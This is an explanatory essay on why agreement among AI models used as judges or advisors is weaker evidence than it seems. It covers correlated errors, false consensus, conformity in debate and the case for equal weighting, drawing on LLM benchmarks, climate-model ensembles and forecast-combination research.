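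Experimental evidence about **training on other models' outputs** is partial. Goel and colleagues trained large models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. They looked at test questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the large model trained on the small model's answers instead, it got 42% of these questions right. They conclude that the small model passed on knowledge the large one lacked. Wrong answers could presumably pass between models in the same way, but the experiment does not show how much of the resemblance between commercial models comes from this.

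The evidence on **preference tuning** is mixed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three small models before and after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method used for such tuning. Each model judged 1,178 pairs of responses under two prompts, making a panel of six judges. After training, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The judges' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the experiment may be weak evidence about the much heavier tuning of commercial models. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found a stronger link between accuracy and similar mistakes in models tuned to follow instructions. That comparison was preliminary and did not separate the effect of tuning from other differences between the models.

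None of these studies measured how **optimising for the same benchmarks** affects the similarity of models' errors. The argument that it matters resembles one made about tuning in climate science. If several developers adjust their models to pass the same test, the models may learn the same shortcuts and the same mistakes in its answer key. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models towards different benchmarks and comparing their errors on new questions.

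### Panels that do little better than one judge

Kohli tested the nine judges, which came from seven developers, on four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks, including the sentence pairs described earlier (MNLI), test inference from short texts and take the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The fourth, RewardBench, tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses to a request. The table compares the panel's majority with its best member and with Kohli's simulation of independent voting.

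| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On the three inference tests, the panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below the simulation. It beat its best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of chance. But Kohli used the answer key to identify the best judge. An overseer without the key could not know which judge to follow, and the best judge on one test was not necessarily the best on another.

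Using judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. On MNLI, pairs from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answer labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

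Ambiguous questions do not explain the result either. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same answer, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the test. This suggests that people's errors are much less alike, but the estimate is probably too high. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from 100 people's answers instead of following the same ten people through the test. Real annotators have habits that carry over from one item to the next, and two who share a habit will often be wrong together. Drawing labels at random for each item removes that source of correlation.

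*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar result in a test of specialist knowledge. It gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a vote of 15 models at that level would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the overseer would have needed to know which model to trust on each question.

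When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing among three wrong options would agree only one-third of the time, but that may not be the right comparison, because the researchers' description doesn't make clear how they counted. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the figure expected by chance is higher than one-third. For three models guessing among three wrong options, it would be 63%.

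Some of the shared errors also came from faulty questions. Among the ten hardest, two asked about a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions can make good advisors fail together for reasons unrelated to their training. But there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, so faulty questions probably account for a small part of the pattern.

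Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The groups matched ability more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These groups are weaker evidence of shared errors than they may seem, because the measure includes correct answers, on which accurate models agree anyway.

### Recent models and the value of mixing

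Hossain and colleagues tested more recent models in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At 92% accuracy, two judges with that correlation are both wrong on almost 5% of the pairs, compared with about 0.6% if their errors were independent.

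The errors of these leading models correlated much less with those of five small open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The average error correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. Part of the gap arises because phi can't exceed about 0.49 at the two groups' average accuracies, 89% and 66%, but 0.07 is low even relative to that maximum.

The table shows Hossain and colleagues' results from combining the five open-weight models with six leading ones (the three above and three versions of Gemini). PKU-SafeRLHF is another set of paired responses, on which the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones.

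| Test and panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: five open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| RewardBench: GPT, Claude, Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| RewardBench: all eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: five open-weight | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: GPT, Claude, Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
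| PKU-SafeRLHF: all eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the mixed panel had a much higher effective number than the three leading models but was less accurate, because it gave five weak judges equal votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was the most accurate of the three panels, but no more accurate than a typical one of the three leading models on its own. Adding less accurate advisors because they make different mistakes therefore seems most useful where the leading advisors are only slightly more accurate than the others.

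Even a low error correlation between pairs of advisors does not show how often all of them, or a majority, will be wrong together. Suppose two panels of three advisors each answer four equally common types of question. In the first panel, a different pair is wrong on each of the first three types, and everyone is right on the fourth. In the second, all three advisors are wrong on the first type, and a different one is wrong on each of the other types. In both panels, every advisor is wrong half the time and the error correlation between every pair is zero. The first panel always includes at least one advisor who is right, but its majority is wrong on three-quarters of the questions. In the second panel, all three advisors are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the majority is right on the rest.

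Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all got the same question wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy on those problems. The 5.2% estimate is based on few failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Question format also mattered. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models were wrong on 12.7%.

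In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Both gaps are small, as in Kohli's panel.

### Why one pair can look both alike and different

Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, but another study found a correlation of only 0.12 between them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks, and correlated those scores. A group of less accurate models had correlations averaging 0.90 with each other. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and probably different versions of the models.

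*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average for the three pairs among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed it. The study compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

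That conclusion may be too strong, because forecasters' errors, like those of climate models, share the chance variation in the outcome. Forecasters might know nothing about a set of yes-or-no events, half of which happen, and each give a probability of 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. This is higher than the correlation between the three AI models' errors, even though the forecasters' noise is independent. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

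An overseer therefore cannot rely on a published correlation between two advisors without checking the task, measure and model versions it was based on. If the town's advisors D and E ran on Claude and Gemini, these studies could support treating them either as nearly independent or as near-duplicates.

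## What agreement shows, and false consensus

An overseer whose advisors all give the same answer will usually feel safe acting on it. The reasoning behind that confidence has three premises:

1. Each advisor is more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false.
2. The advisors err independently.
3. They all endorse the claim.

If the premises hold, the advisors' agreement makes the claim more likely to be true. How likely depends on the claim's probability before they answered, which the premises don't specify. Suppose five independent advisors, each right 70% of the time whichever answer is correct, all say that a storm will overtop the town's present sea wall this winter. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, so all five multiply them by about 69. That raises a probability of 50% to 98.6%, but if the town knows that such a storm comes about once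 in a hundred winters, the probability rises from 1% to only 41%.

Unanimity can count against a claim if the first premise fails. If a question is so misleading that each advisor is right only 40% of the time, five independent endorsements lower the claim's probability from 50% to 12%.

### If the advisors may have copied

The second premise matters just as much. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all five advisors took their answer from one source, which is right 70% of the time, and a 60% chance that they err independently. The probability that all five endorse a true claim is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7⁵ = 0.381. For a false claim it is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3⁵ = 0.121. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.1 instead of 69.

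| Chance that all five copied one source | All endorse a true claim | All endorse a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% | 0.24% | 69 | 98.6% |
| 1% | 17.3% | 0.54% | 32 | 97.0% |
| 10% | 22.1% | 3.2% | 6.9 | 87.3% |
| 40% | 38.1% | 12.1% | 3.1 | 75.8% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 70.0% |

Even a 1% chance of copying cuts the ratio by more than half. Five independent advisors would all be wrong on only about one question in 400, so copying is the most likely explanation of a unanimous wrong answer even when it is rare.

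Agreement is also evidence of copying. Five independent advisors of this quality are unanimous on 17% of questions, while copiers always are. An overseer who initially thought copying 40% likely should therefore raise that to 80% after seeing five identical answers. For the same reason, adding more advisors who agree eventually weakens the evidence for their answer. With the same initial 40% chance of copying, the likelihood ratio in favour of a unanimous answer is 3.6 for three advisors, 3.1 for five and 2.5 for ten.

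A four-to-one vote gives a ratio of 12.7. The lone dissenter makes the majority more credible because the vote could not have split if all five advisors had copied. In practice, however, copying rarely includes every advisor. A, B and C might repeat one source while D happens to agree with them, and E's dissent would not rule this out.

*False consensus* is strong agreement on a wrong answer, produced by a shared cause rather than by separate evidence. The simplest cause is copying, but an outdated sea-level figure in every advisor's training data would have the same effect.

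### The dispute over climate models

*What does it mean when climate models agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010) found 118 articles published since 1990 in six leading climate journals that treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence. The paper takes its standard for judging agreement from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies the world in ways that are strictly false. If models with different simplifications still give the same result, the result probably does not come from the simplifications. This reasoning fails if the models are not independent, just as getting the same image of a slide from two very similar microscopes adds little confidence in the image.

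Pirtle and colleagues add that selecting good models may leave a group that is less independent of one another. A study of the South Asian monsoon began with 22 models and kept the six best suited to simulating it. A study of Arctic sea ice also kept six, chosen because they matched past ice. Only one model was in both groups. The models in each group may share whatever makes them suitable for the task, which would make their agreement about the future weaker evidence.

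In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows when current models agree on a hypothesis about the future that scientists want to investigate and don't already think very likely or very unlikely. Parker considered arguments that the hypothesis is then likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. None of these arguments worked for those models, which all omit some processes and share doubtful simplifications of others. When one model is inaccurate, another is also more likely to be inaccurate. Parker concluded that the value of agreement as evidence is largely unknown, not that agreement counts against a hypothesis.

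Another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, defends a different inference in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015). Lloyd accepts that many climate models are too closely related to count as separate measurements in the way that the physicist Jean Perrin's thirteen methods of estimating Avogadro's number do. Lloyd's argument instead starts from what the models share. All the available models that include greenhouse gases as a cause produce warming in the late twentieth century, although they represent other processes differently. If separate evidence supports their differing assumptions about those processes, and the simulated warming matches the observed warming, scientists have more reason to believe that greenhouse gases are a cause of it.

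Lloyd's conclusion is about explaining past warming, and a good explanation need not predict well. Exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles but does not reliably predict who will fall ill. An overseer could apply Lloyd's idea to the reasons advisors give. If D and E both attribute the flood risk to sinking land, use different tide records that the town can check, and correctly reproduce past floods, the town has more reason to believe that the land is sinking. The parallel is imperfect because the reason a language model gives may not be what produced its answer.

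### Dethier's defence of agreement, and its limits

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that the critics blame the models for a fault in the way people use agreement. On a yes-or-no question, agreement supports "yes" if two conditions hold. Each model must be more likely to give that answer when it is true than when it is false. And the models' clustering must not be so much easier to explain if the answer is false that this outweighs their separate support. As a formula,

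combined likelihood ratio = product of the separate ratios × S(true) / S(false),

where S is the probability that all the models give the answer, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. In Dethier's example, ten models are each 1.5 times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true, so the product is 58. Even if S is five times larger when the claim is false, the combined ratio is about 12, which turns even odds into a probability of 92%.

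Dethier calls these numbers arbitrary and, if anything, too pessimistic, but for AI advisors they may be too optimistic. If all ten models copied one source, the factor would be 38 instead of five, and the combined ratio would be 1.5. In the earlier example of five advisors with a 40% chance of copying, the factor is 22. A factor of five makes ten models worth about six independent ones, whereas Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two. Dethier's more modest claim still holds, because even complete copying leaves the ratio above 1, so agreement is still some evidence unless the shared source is worse than chance.

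Parker and Dethier differ mainly on how much agreement among models counts for, which scientists can't measure directly for outcomes decades ahead. Dethier offers indirect evidence from cases where scientists can compare climate models with observations. In those cases, the models' errors tend to be larger when their results are more spread out. If the models usually agreed on falsehoods, their errors would tend to be larger when their results were closer together.

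Even if the models were independent, their agreement also couldn't help anyone choose between overlapping ranges. If every model's estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide falls between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, then every estimate also falls between 1 and 5 °C. The models agree on both ranges, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one to the other. Dethier argues that most open questions in climate science involve choosing between overlapping ranges. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged 1.5 to 4.5 °C to be the likely range. Its models gave values from 2.1 to 4.7 °C, not all within that range, and the panel also drew on other evidence. Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the spread of the estimates, not just the fact that they all fall within some limits.

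The town has the same difficulty. Its five advisors all recommend more than 2 metres, which is useful for deciding whether to replace a 2-metre wall. But they also agree that the new wall should be between 2 and 5 metres high, and between 1 and 10, so the engineers cannot choose a height from the advisors' agreement alone.

### When agreement among AI models tracks the truth

An overseer can check whether AI advisors tend to agree on falsehoods by asking them questions with known answers. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions (*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, 2026). On the 153 questions where the most popular answer was right, a median of 88% of the models chose it. On the 16 where it was wrong, the median was 56%. At least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer for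 only one question. Agreement was less reliable for Kohli's nine judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

Agreement can even do better than a purpose-built checker at choosing solutions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem independently. From 12 candidate solutions by one of the models, Liu then picked one whose final answer had the most support among the four. For comparison, four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions, chose from the same 12 candidates.

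On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, agreement picked a correct solution 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for the verifiers. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, it picked a correct solution 35.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% to 32.3% for the verifiers. On each test, its lead was statistically significant over three of the verifiers but not over the best one. Agreement needed no special training, which is a considerable advantage on subjects that have no verifier.

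Asking several models worked better than asking one model many times. On 30 competition problems, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while the most common answer among four different models was right 70% of the time. Errors were more correlated between repeated answers from one model (0.68 on average) than between models from different families (0.47).

Unanimous answers were more reliable in some subjects than in others. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten options per question. The GPQA figure comes from only about 26 questions. Six of the unanimous answers were marked wrong, but Liu found that two of these were correct but written in a form the grading program did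 not recognise. The MMLU-Pro result is firmer, since the panel gave the same wrong answer to 143 of 1,000 questions.

Liu explains the pattern by how wrong answers spread out. In the simplest version of the explanation, there is one especially tempting wrong answer, and a model that errs gives it with probability *s*. For a panel of M models,

P(all agree on a wrong answer) = s^M × P(all are wrong).

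Suppose four advisors are each right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, all four are right on 49.5% of questions and all four are wrong on 12.3%. The value of their agreement depends heavily on *s*.

| Chance that a wrong advisor gives the tempting wrong answer | All four agree on it | Right when unanimous |
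|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 86% |
| 100%, as on any yes-or-no question | 12.3% | 80% |

Unanimity is therefore the strongest evidence when the advisors could have given many different wrong answers. This fits Dethier's argument, because exact answers exclude one another, while ranges can overlap. If the town's five advisors had each calculated 3.17 metres without seeing the others' work, the match would be hard to explain as chance, whereas five votes for "raise the wall" would be weaker evidence.

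Models can agree exactly because they share a habit. In one GPQA case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the energy per gram. In another, they made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and all calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Flood advisors could likewise agree to the centimetre because they all used the same textbook allowance for waves. Liu adds that when panel members differ greatly in ability, voting does not beat the strongest member. Liu suggests estimating the risk of unanimous error in advance by testing the models on a few hundred questions on the subject with known answers.

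### Panels that accept altered facts

Unanimity is almost worthless for some kinds of claim. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small open-weight models to accept or reject short factual claims without reference material. Some claims were true, and in others the researchers had changed a number or replaced a name with a plausible alternative.

| Alteration | All three accept a true claim | All three accept an altered claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from even odds |
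|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 27.3% | 20.1% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Name | 39.4% | 3.5% | 11 | 92% |

Agreement among the same three models was thus strong evidence about names and hardly any evidence about numbers. The average correlation between their errors on altered claims was almost the same, 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, so an overseer could not have used the correlations to decide which agreement to trust. Much of the difference came from the first premise. A majority of the models accepted 43% of the claims with altered numbers and only 58% of the true ones, so each model was individually poor at telling them apart.

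Larger models also agreed on false claims. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small models unanimously accepted 10, while three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21. All of these are fairly old open-weight models, and the leading commercial models may well make fewer such mistakes.

A common safeguard sends cases for further checking when the judges disagree, but this can't catch errors they all make. Zhou and Lin instead gave the same three models every claim the majority had accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Acceptance of false claims with altered numbers fell from 43% to zero.

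The references made this easy because they directly contradicted the altered claims. When the evidence for scientific claims came from a simple search program, acceptance of false claims fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true ones also fell, from 60% to about 30%. References made the results worse for false claims that contradicted themselves. The majority accepted 1% of these without references and 14% when it checked every claim against one, perhaps because the models checked for a match with the text and missed the faulty logic.

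Although no reference book gives the right height for the town's wall, the engineers can look up the tide records and sea-level figures that the advisors rely on. This is most worthwhile when all five advisors rely on the same record or figure.

### Agreement from shared reading and from conversation

Giving every advisor the same background material can increase agreement without making the majority more reliable. Farajiamiri and colleagues asked their 34 models the radiology questions again, this time giving every model the same report on each question, which an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference source. Median agreement rose from 85% to 97%, and the average share of models that were right rose from 74% to 81%, with several of the weaker models improving most. But the most popular answer was right on 149 questions, down from 153.

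A drop of four questions may be chance, but an overseer who saw agreement rise to 97% would have expected an improvement. The number of questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer rose from one to three. In the worst case, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points after they read the report. A shared report can therefore help an overseer who must rely on a single weak advisor but mislead one who counts votes.

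Material arranged to mislead has a much stronger effect. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models social media posts that were individually true but together suggested a rumour without establishing it. For example, when a count of 13 people appeared among reports of hostages, some models took it to mean 13 hostages. Five runs of a model read the same posts without communicating and then voted. The majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, which reviewed the posts and all five reports, accepted 58% to 70%.

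These figures measure how often the models accepted claims that the posts did not support, and some of the rumours may have been true. The five voters were also copies of one model, so a mixed panel might do better. The result still shows that a vote and a review can both fail when both rely on the same selection of facts. Hu and colleagues had more success with a program that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim. Giving the models the program's verdict improved their accuracy by 6 to 29 percentage points.

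Advisors that talk to one another can also come to agree without exchanging any evidence. People do this too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. The volunteers repeated that answer about a third of the time, although people who judged alone almost never made the mistake.

A simple model shows how such conformity affects a panel. Suppose five advisors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 84% of the time. The advisors then talk, and at each step one random advisor adopts the answer of another random advisor, until all five agree. The chance that they settle on a given answer equals the share of advisors that held it at the start, so the unanimous answer is right 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor. If the minority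 always adopts the majority's answer instead, the unanimous answer is right 84% of the time, the same as the initial vote. An overseer who saw only the final answers and assumed they were independent would calculate a 98.6% chance that the unanimous answer was right.

Choi, Zhu and Li reach a similar conclusion about debates between language models in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They prove that, under their assumptions, debate alone does not change the expected probability of a right answer. In their tests on seven benchmarks, majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate.

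Conversation can still help when an advisor shares something the others lacked. If E has noticed that the town's tide gauge is sinking and tells the others, they have a good reason to raise their figures. The town can distinguish this from conformity by recording each recommendation before the advisors see one another's, and asking for the reason for every change. If D moves from 3.0 to 4.5 metres and can cite nothing but E's figure, the town still has only one argument for a 4.5-metre wall.

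## The case for equal weights

If the advisors still disagree after giving their reasons, the simplest thing an overseer can do is average their answers with equal weights. Climate scientists call this "model democracy", or one model, one vote. It has often done as well as more sophisticated rules, even though it ignores shared base models and differences in accuracy. This is partly because of some simple algebra and partly because unequal weights are easy to get wrong.

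### What an average guarantees

Let xᵢ be advisor i's answer, m the mean of all the answers and t the truth. Each advisor's error has two parts, xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t). Squaring it gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

The middle term averages zero across the advisors, because the distances above the mean balance those below it. That leaves

average squared error of the advisors = squared error of the mean + spread,

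where the spread is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Suppose the right height for the town's flood wall is 4 metres.

| Advisor | Height | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 m | 3.61 | 0.49 |
| B | 2.2 m | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| C | 2.2 m | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| D | 3.0 m | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| E | 4.5 m | 0.25 | 2.89 |
| Average | 2.8 m | 2.27 | 0.83 |

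The mean is 1.2 metres too low, so its squared error is 1.44. Adding the spread, 0.83, gives the advisors' average squared error, 2.27. The town can calculate the spread without knowing the right height. Whatever that height is, the mean's squared error is 0.83 lower than the advisors' average, so the mean is a better choice than an advisor picked at random.

The mean may still be far from the truth, and here D and E are both closer. The algebra guarantees only that at least one advisor is no better than the mean. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, states that at least one model is always as good as the average or better. That is usually true of a single quantity, but it would be false here if the right height were between 2.5 and 2.9 metres, because the mean would then be closer than any of the five advisors.

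The guarantee also depends on how the overseer measures error. Rougier shows in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* that it holds for any convex measure of loss, roughly one in which each further metre of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. The loss from a flood wall that is too low may not be convex, because if the town needs 4 metres, the storm overtops every lower wall. Following a randomly chosen advisor would then keep the town dry one time in five, but following the mean never would.

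The formula also doesn't show that more varied advisors give a better average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against this inference because changing the spread also changes at least one of the other two terms. If A recommended 0.1 metres instead of 2.1, the spread would more than double, but the mean would fall to 2.4 metres, even further from 4.

### One wall or many

An average is more likely to beat every member when the overseer scores it on many quantities at once. The blog post *When is the mean better than all models?* (Annan, 2010) considers a case where the models and the truth are all random draws from the same bell curve. On each quantity, the squared error of a randomly chosen model is on average twice that of the centre of the curve. A random model beats the centre 35% of the time on one quantity, 7% of the time over ten independent quantities, and 2% of the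 time over twenty.

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report, the models' average often had a smaller error than all or almost all of the individual models. Rougier shows that this can happen even if the models' biases do not cancel. Suppose the town wants wall heights for many stretches of coast. Each of five advisors recommends walls that are 0.5 metres too low on average, with independent local errors whose standard deviation is 1 metre. Each advisor's mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, but the mean squared error of their average recommendation is only 0.25 + 1/5 = 0.45.

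The average does badly if most of the biases are large and in the same direction. If four advisors recommend walls 2 metres too low on average and the fifth has no bias, the average of all five recommendations has a mean squared error of 2.76, compared with 1 for the fifth advisor alone.

### Combining ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters often give a range or a full probability distribution instead of a single figure, and these are frequently too narrow. Weigel describes each such forecast as the sum of the predictable part of the outcome, an error that shifts the whole forecast, and a scatter that is too small. Pooling forecasts with different shifts widens the range, and averaging their centres cancels some of the shifts, so a combination can do better than its best member. Even a poor model can improve the result if its only fault is overconfidence, but not if it misses the predictable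 part altogether. For example, a seasonal model that can't simulate El Niño would probably make the combination worse.

None of this works if the models all have the same shift. Suppose each advisor's distribution for the wall height has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, but its centre is typically 1 metre from the right height.

| Forecast | Stated uncertainty (standard deviation) | Typical error of the centre |
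|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 0.30 m | 1.00 m |
| Five pooled, independent shifts | 0.94 m | 0.45 m |
| Five pooled, shifts correlated at 0.8 | 0.50 m | 0.92 m |

If the advisors' shifts are independent, the pooled forecast is better and no longer overconfident. But if the shifts are correlated, its centre is hardly better than one advisor's and its range is still much too narrow. Weigel notes that because real models often share errors, widening a single model's ranges according to how often they missed in the past can work as well as combining several models.

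Averaging climate models can leave much of their error in place. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues averaged the simulated present-day temperatures of increasing numbers of models. The error fell considerably up to about five models and barely changed after ten, when it was still more than half of a single model's error. With 22 models, the error was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent.

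### What wrong weights cost

Unequal weights can improve on a plain average if the overseer knows which advisors are better. For example, if two advisors make independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, the best weights are two-thirds for the better advisor and one-third for the other.

| Weights (better, worse) | Working | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3 | 4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2 | 0.67 |
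| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 | 0.75 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 1/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 2 | 1.00 |

The right weights reduce the error variance by 11% compared with equal weights, but confusing the two advisors raises it by 33%.

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) studied the risk of unequal weights with seasonal forecasts, which scientists can check against what happened. They used about 40 years of retrospective summer temperature forecasts from two prediction systems, one European and one British. An equal average did substantially better than either system alone, and weights based on all 40 years did better still. But weights based on fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

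The same researchers then simulated climate projections with two models of varying relative skill. Compared with equal weights, wrong weights could reduce accuracy by more than the best weights improved it, particularly when natural variability was high. Real climate projections offer even less evidence for choosing weights than seasonal forecasts do, because there is no record of many past centuries of greenhouse warming on which to score the models.

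Economists had already met the same difficulty. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson named it the *forecast combination puzzle*: simple averages of forecasts repeatedly beat combinations with carefully estimated weights. The usual explanation is that the estimates are too noisy. As *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) puts it in a formula, estimating the weight for a pair of forecasts adds

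variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

to the error variance of the combination. In the example above, the difference between the two advisors' forecasts has a variance of 3. Equal weights are off by 1/6, which costs (1/6)² × 3 = 0.083. Estimated weights do better only if they are typically off by less than 1/6. With a standard regression, that takes roughly ten past questions.

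If the error variances are 1 and 1.2, however, the best weight for the better advisor is 0.545, so equal weights are almost right and estimated weights need roughly 120 past questions to beat them. With more advisors, there are more weights to estimate, which requires more questions. Estimated weights also depend on the future resembling the past. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that sudden changes in the economy can make them unreliable, and a new version of an AI advisor could have the same effect.

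Noisy weights may not fully explain the forecast combination puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that they have no first-order effect on the usual statistical test of whether one combination beats another, and attributes the puzzle to forecasters' normal practice of fitting the individual models before choosing the weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to produce the combined forecast directly, without a separate step for estimating weights. The network beat an equal average of two component forecasts in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, so there was still little to gain from abandoning equal weights.

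### Is the truth at the centre of the ensemble?

The value of adding advisors depends on where the truth lies relative to their answers. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) contrasts two readings. In the *truth-centred* reading, the models scatter around the truth, while in the *statistically indistinguishable* reading, the truth is like another draw from the same population as the models, so it may lie anywhere a model might.

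The table compares the two, with the variance of the models' answers set to 1. Its last two columns give the chance that the truth lies above or below every answer.

| Number of advisors | Squared error of mean, truth at centre | Squared error of mean, truth as one more draw | Truth outside range, truth at centre | Truth outside range, truth as one more draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | – | – |
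| 5 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 6% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0002% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The mean of enough advisors' answers will approach the truth if the truth lies at the centre of the distribution those answers are drawn from. If the truth is instead one more draw from that distribution, extra advisors help to map out the possible answers, but the error of their mean never falls below 71% (the square root of one half) of a single advisor's. The temperature errors that Knutti and colleagues measured levelled off at somewhat more than half of a single model's, much nearer to 71% than to zero.

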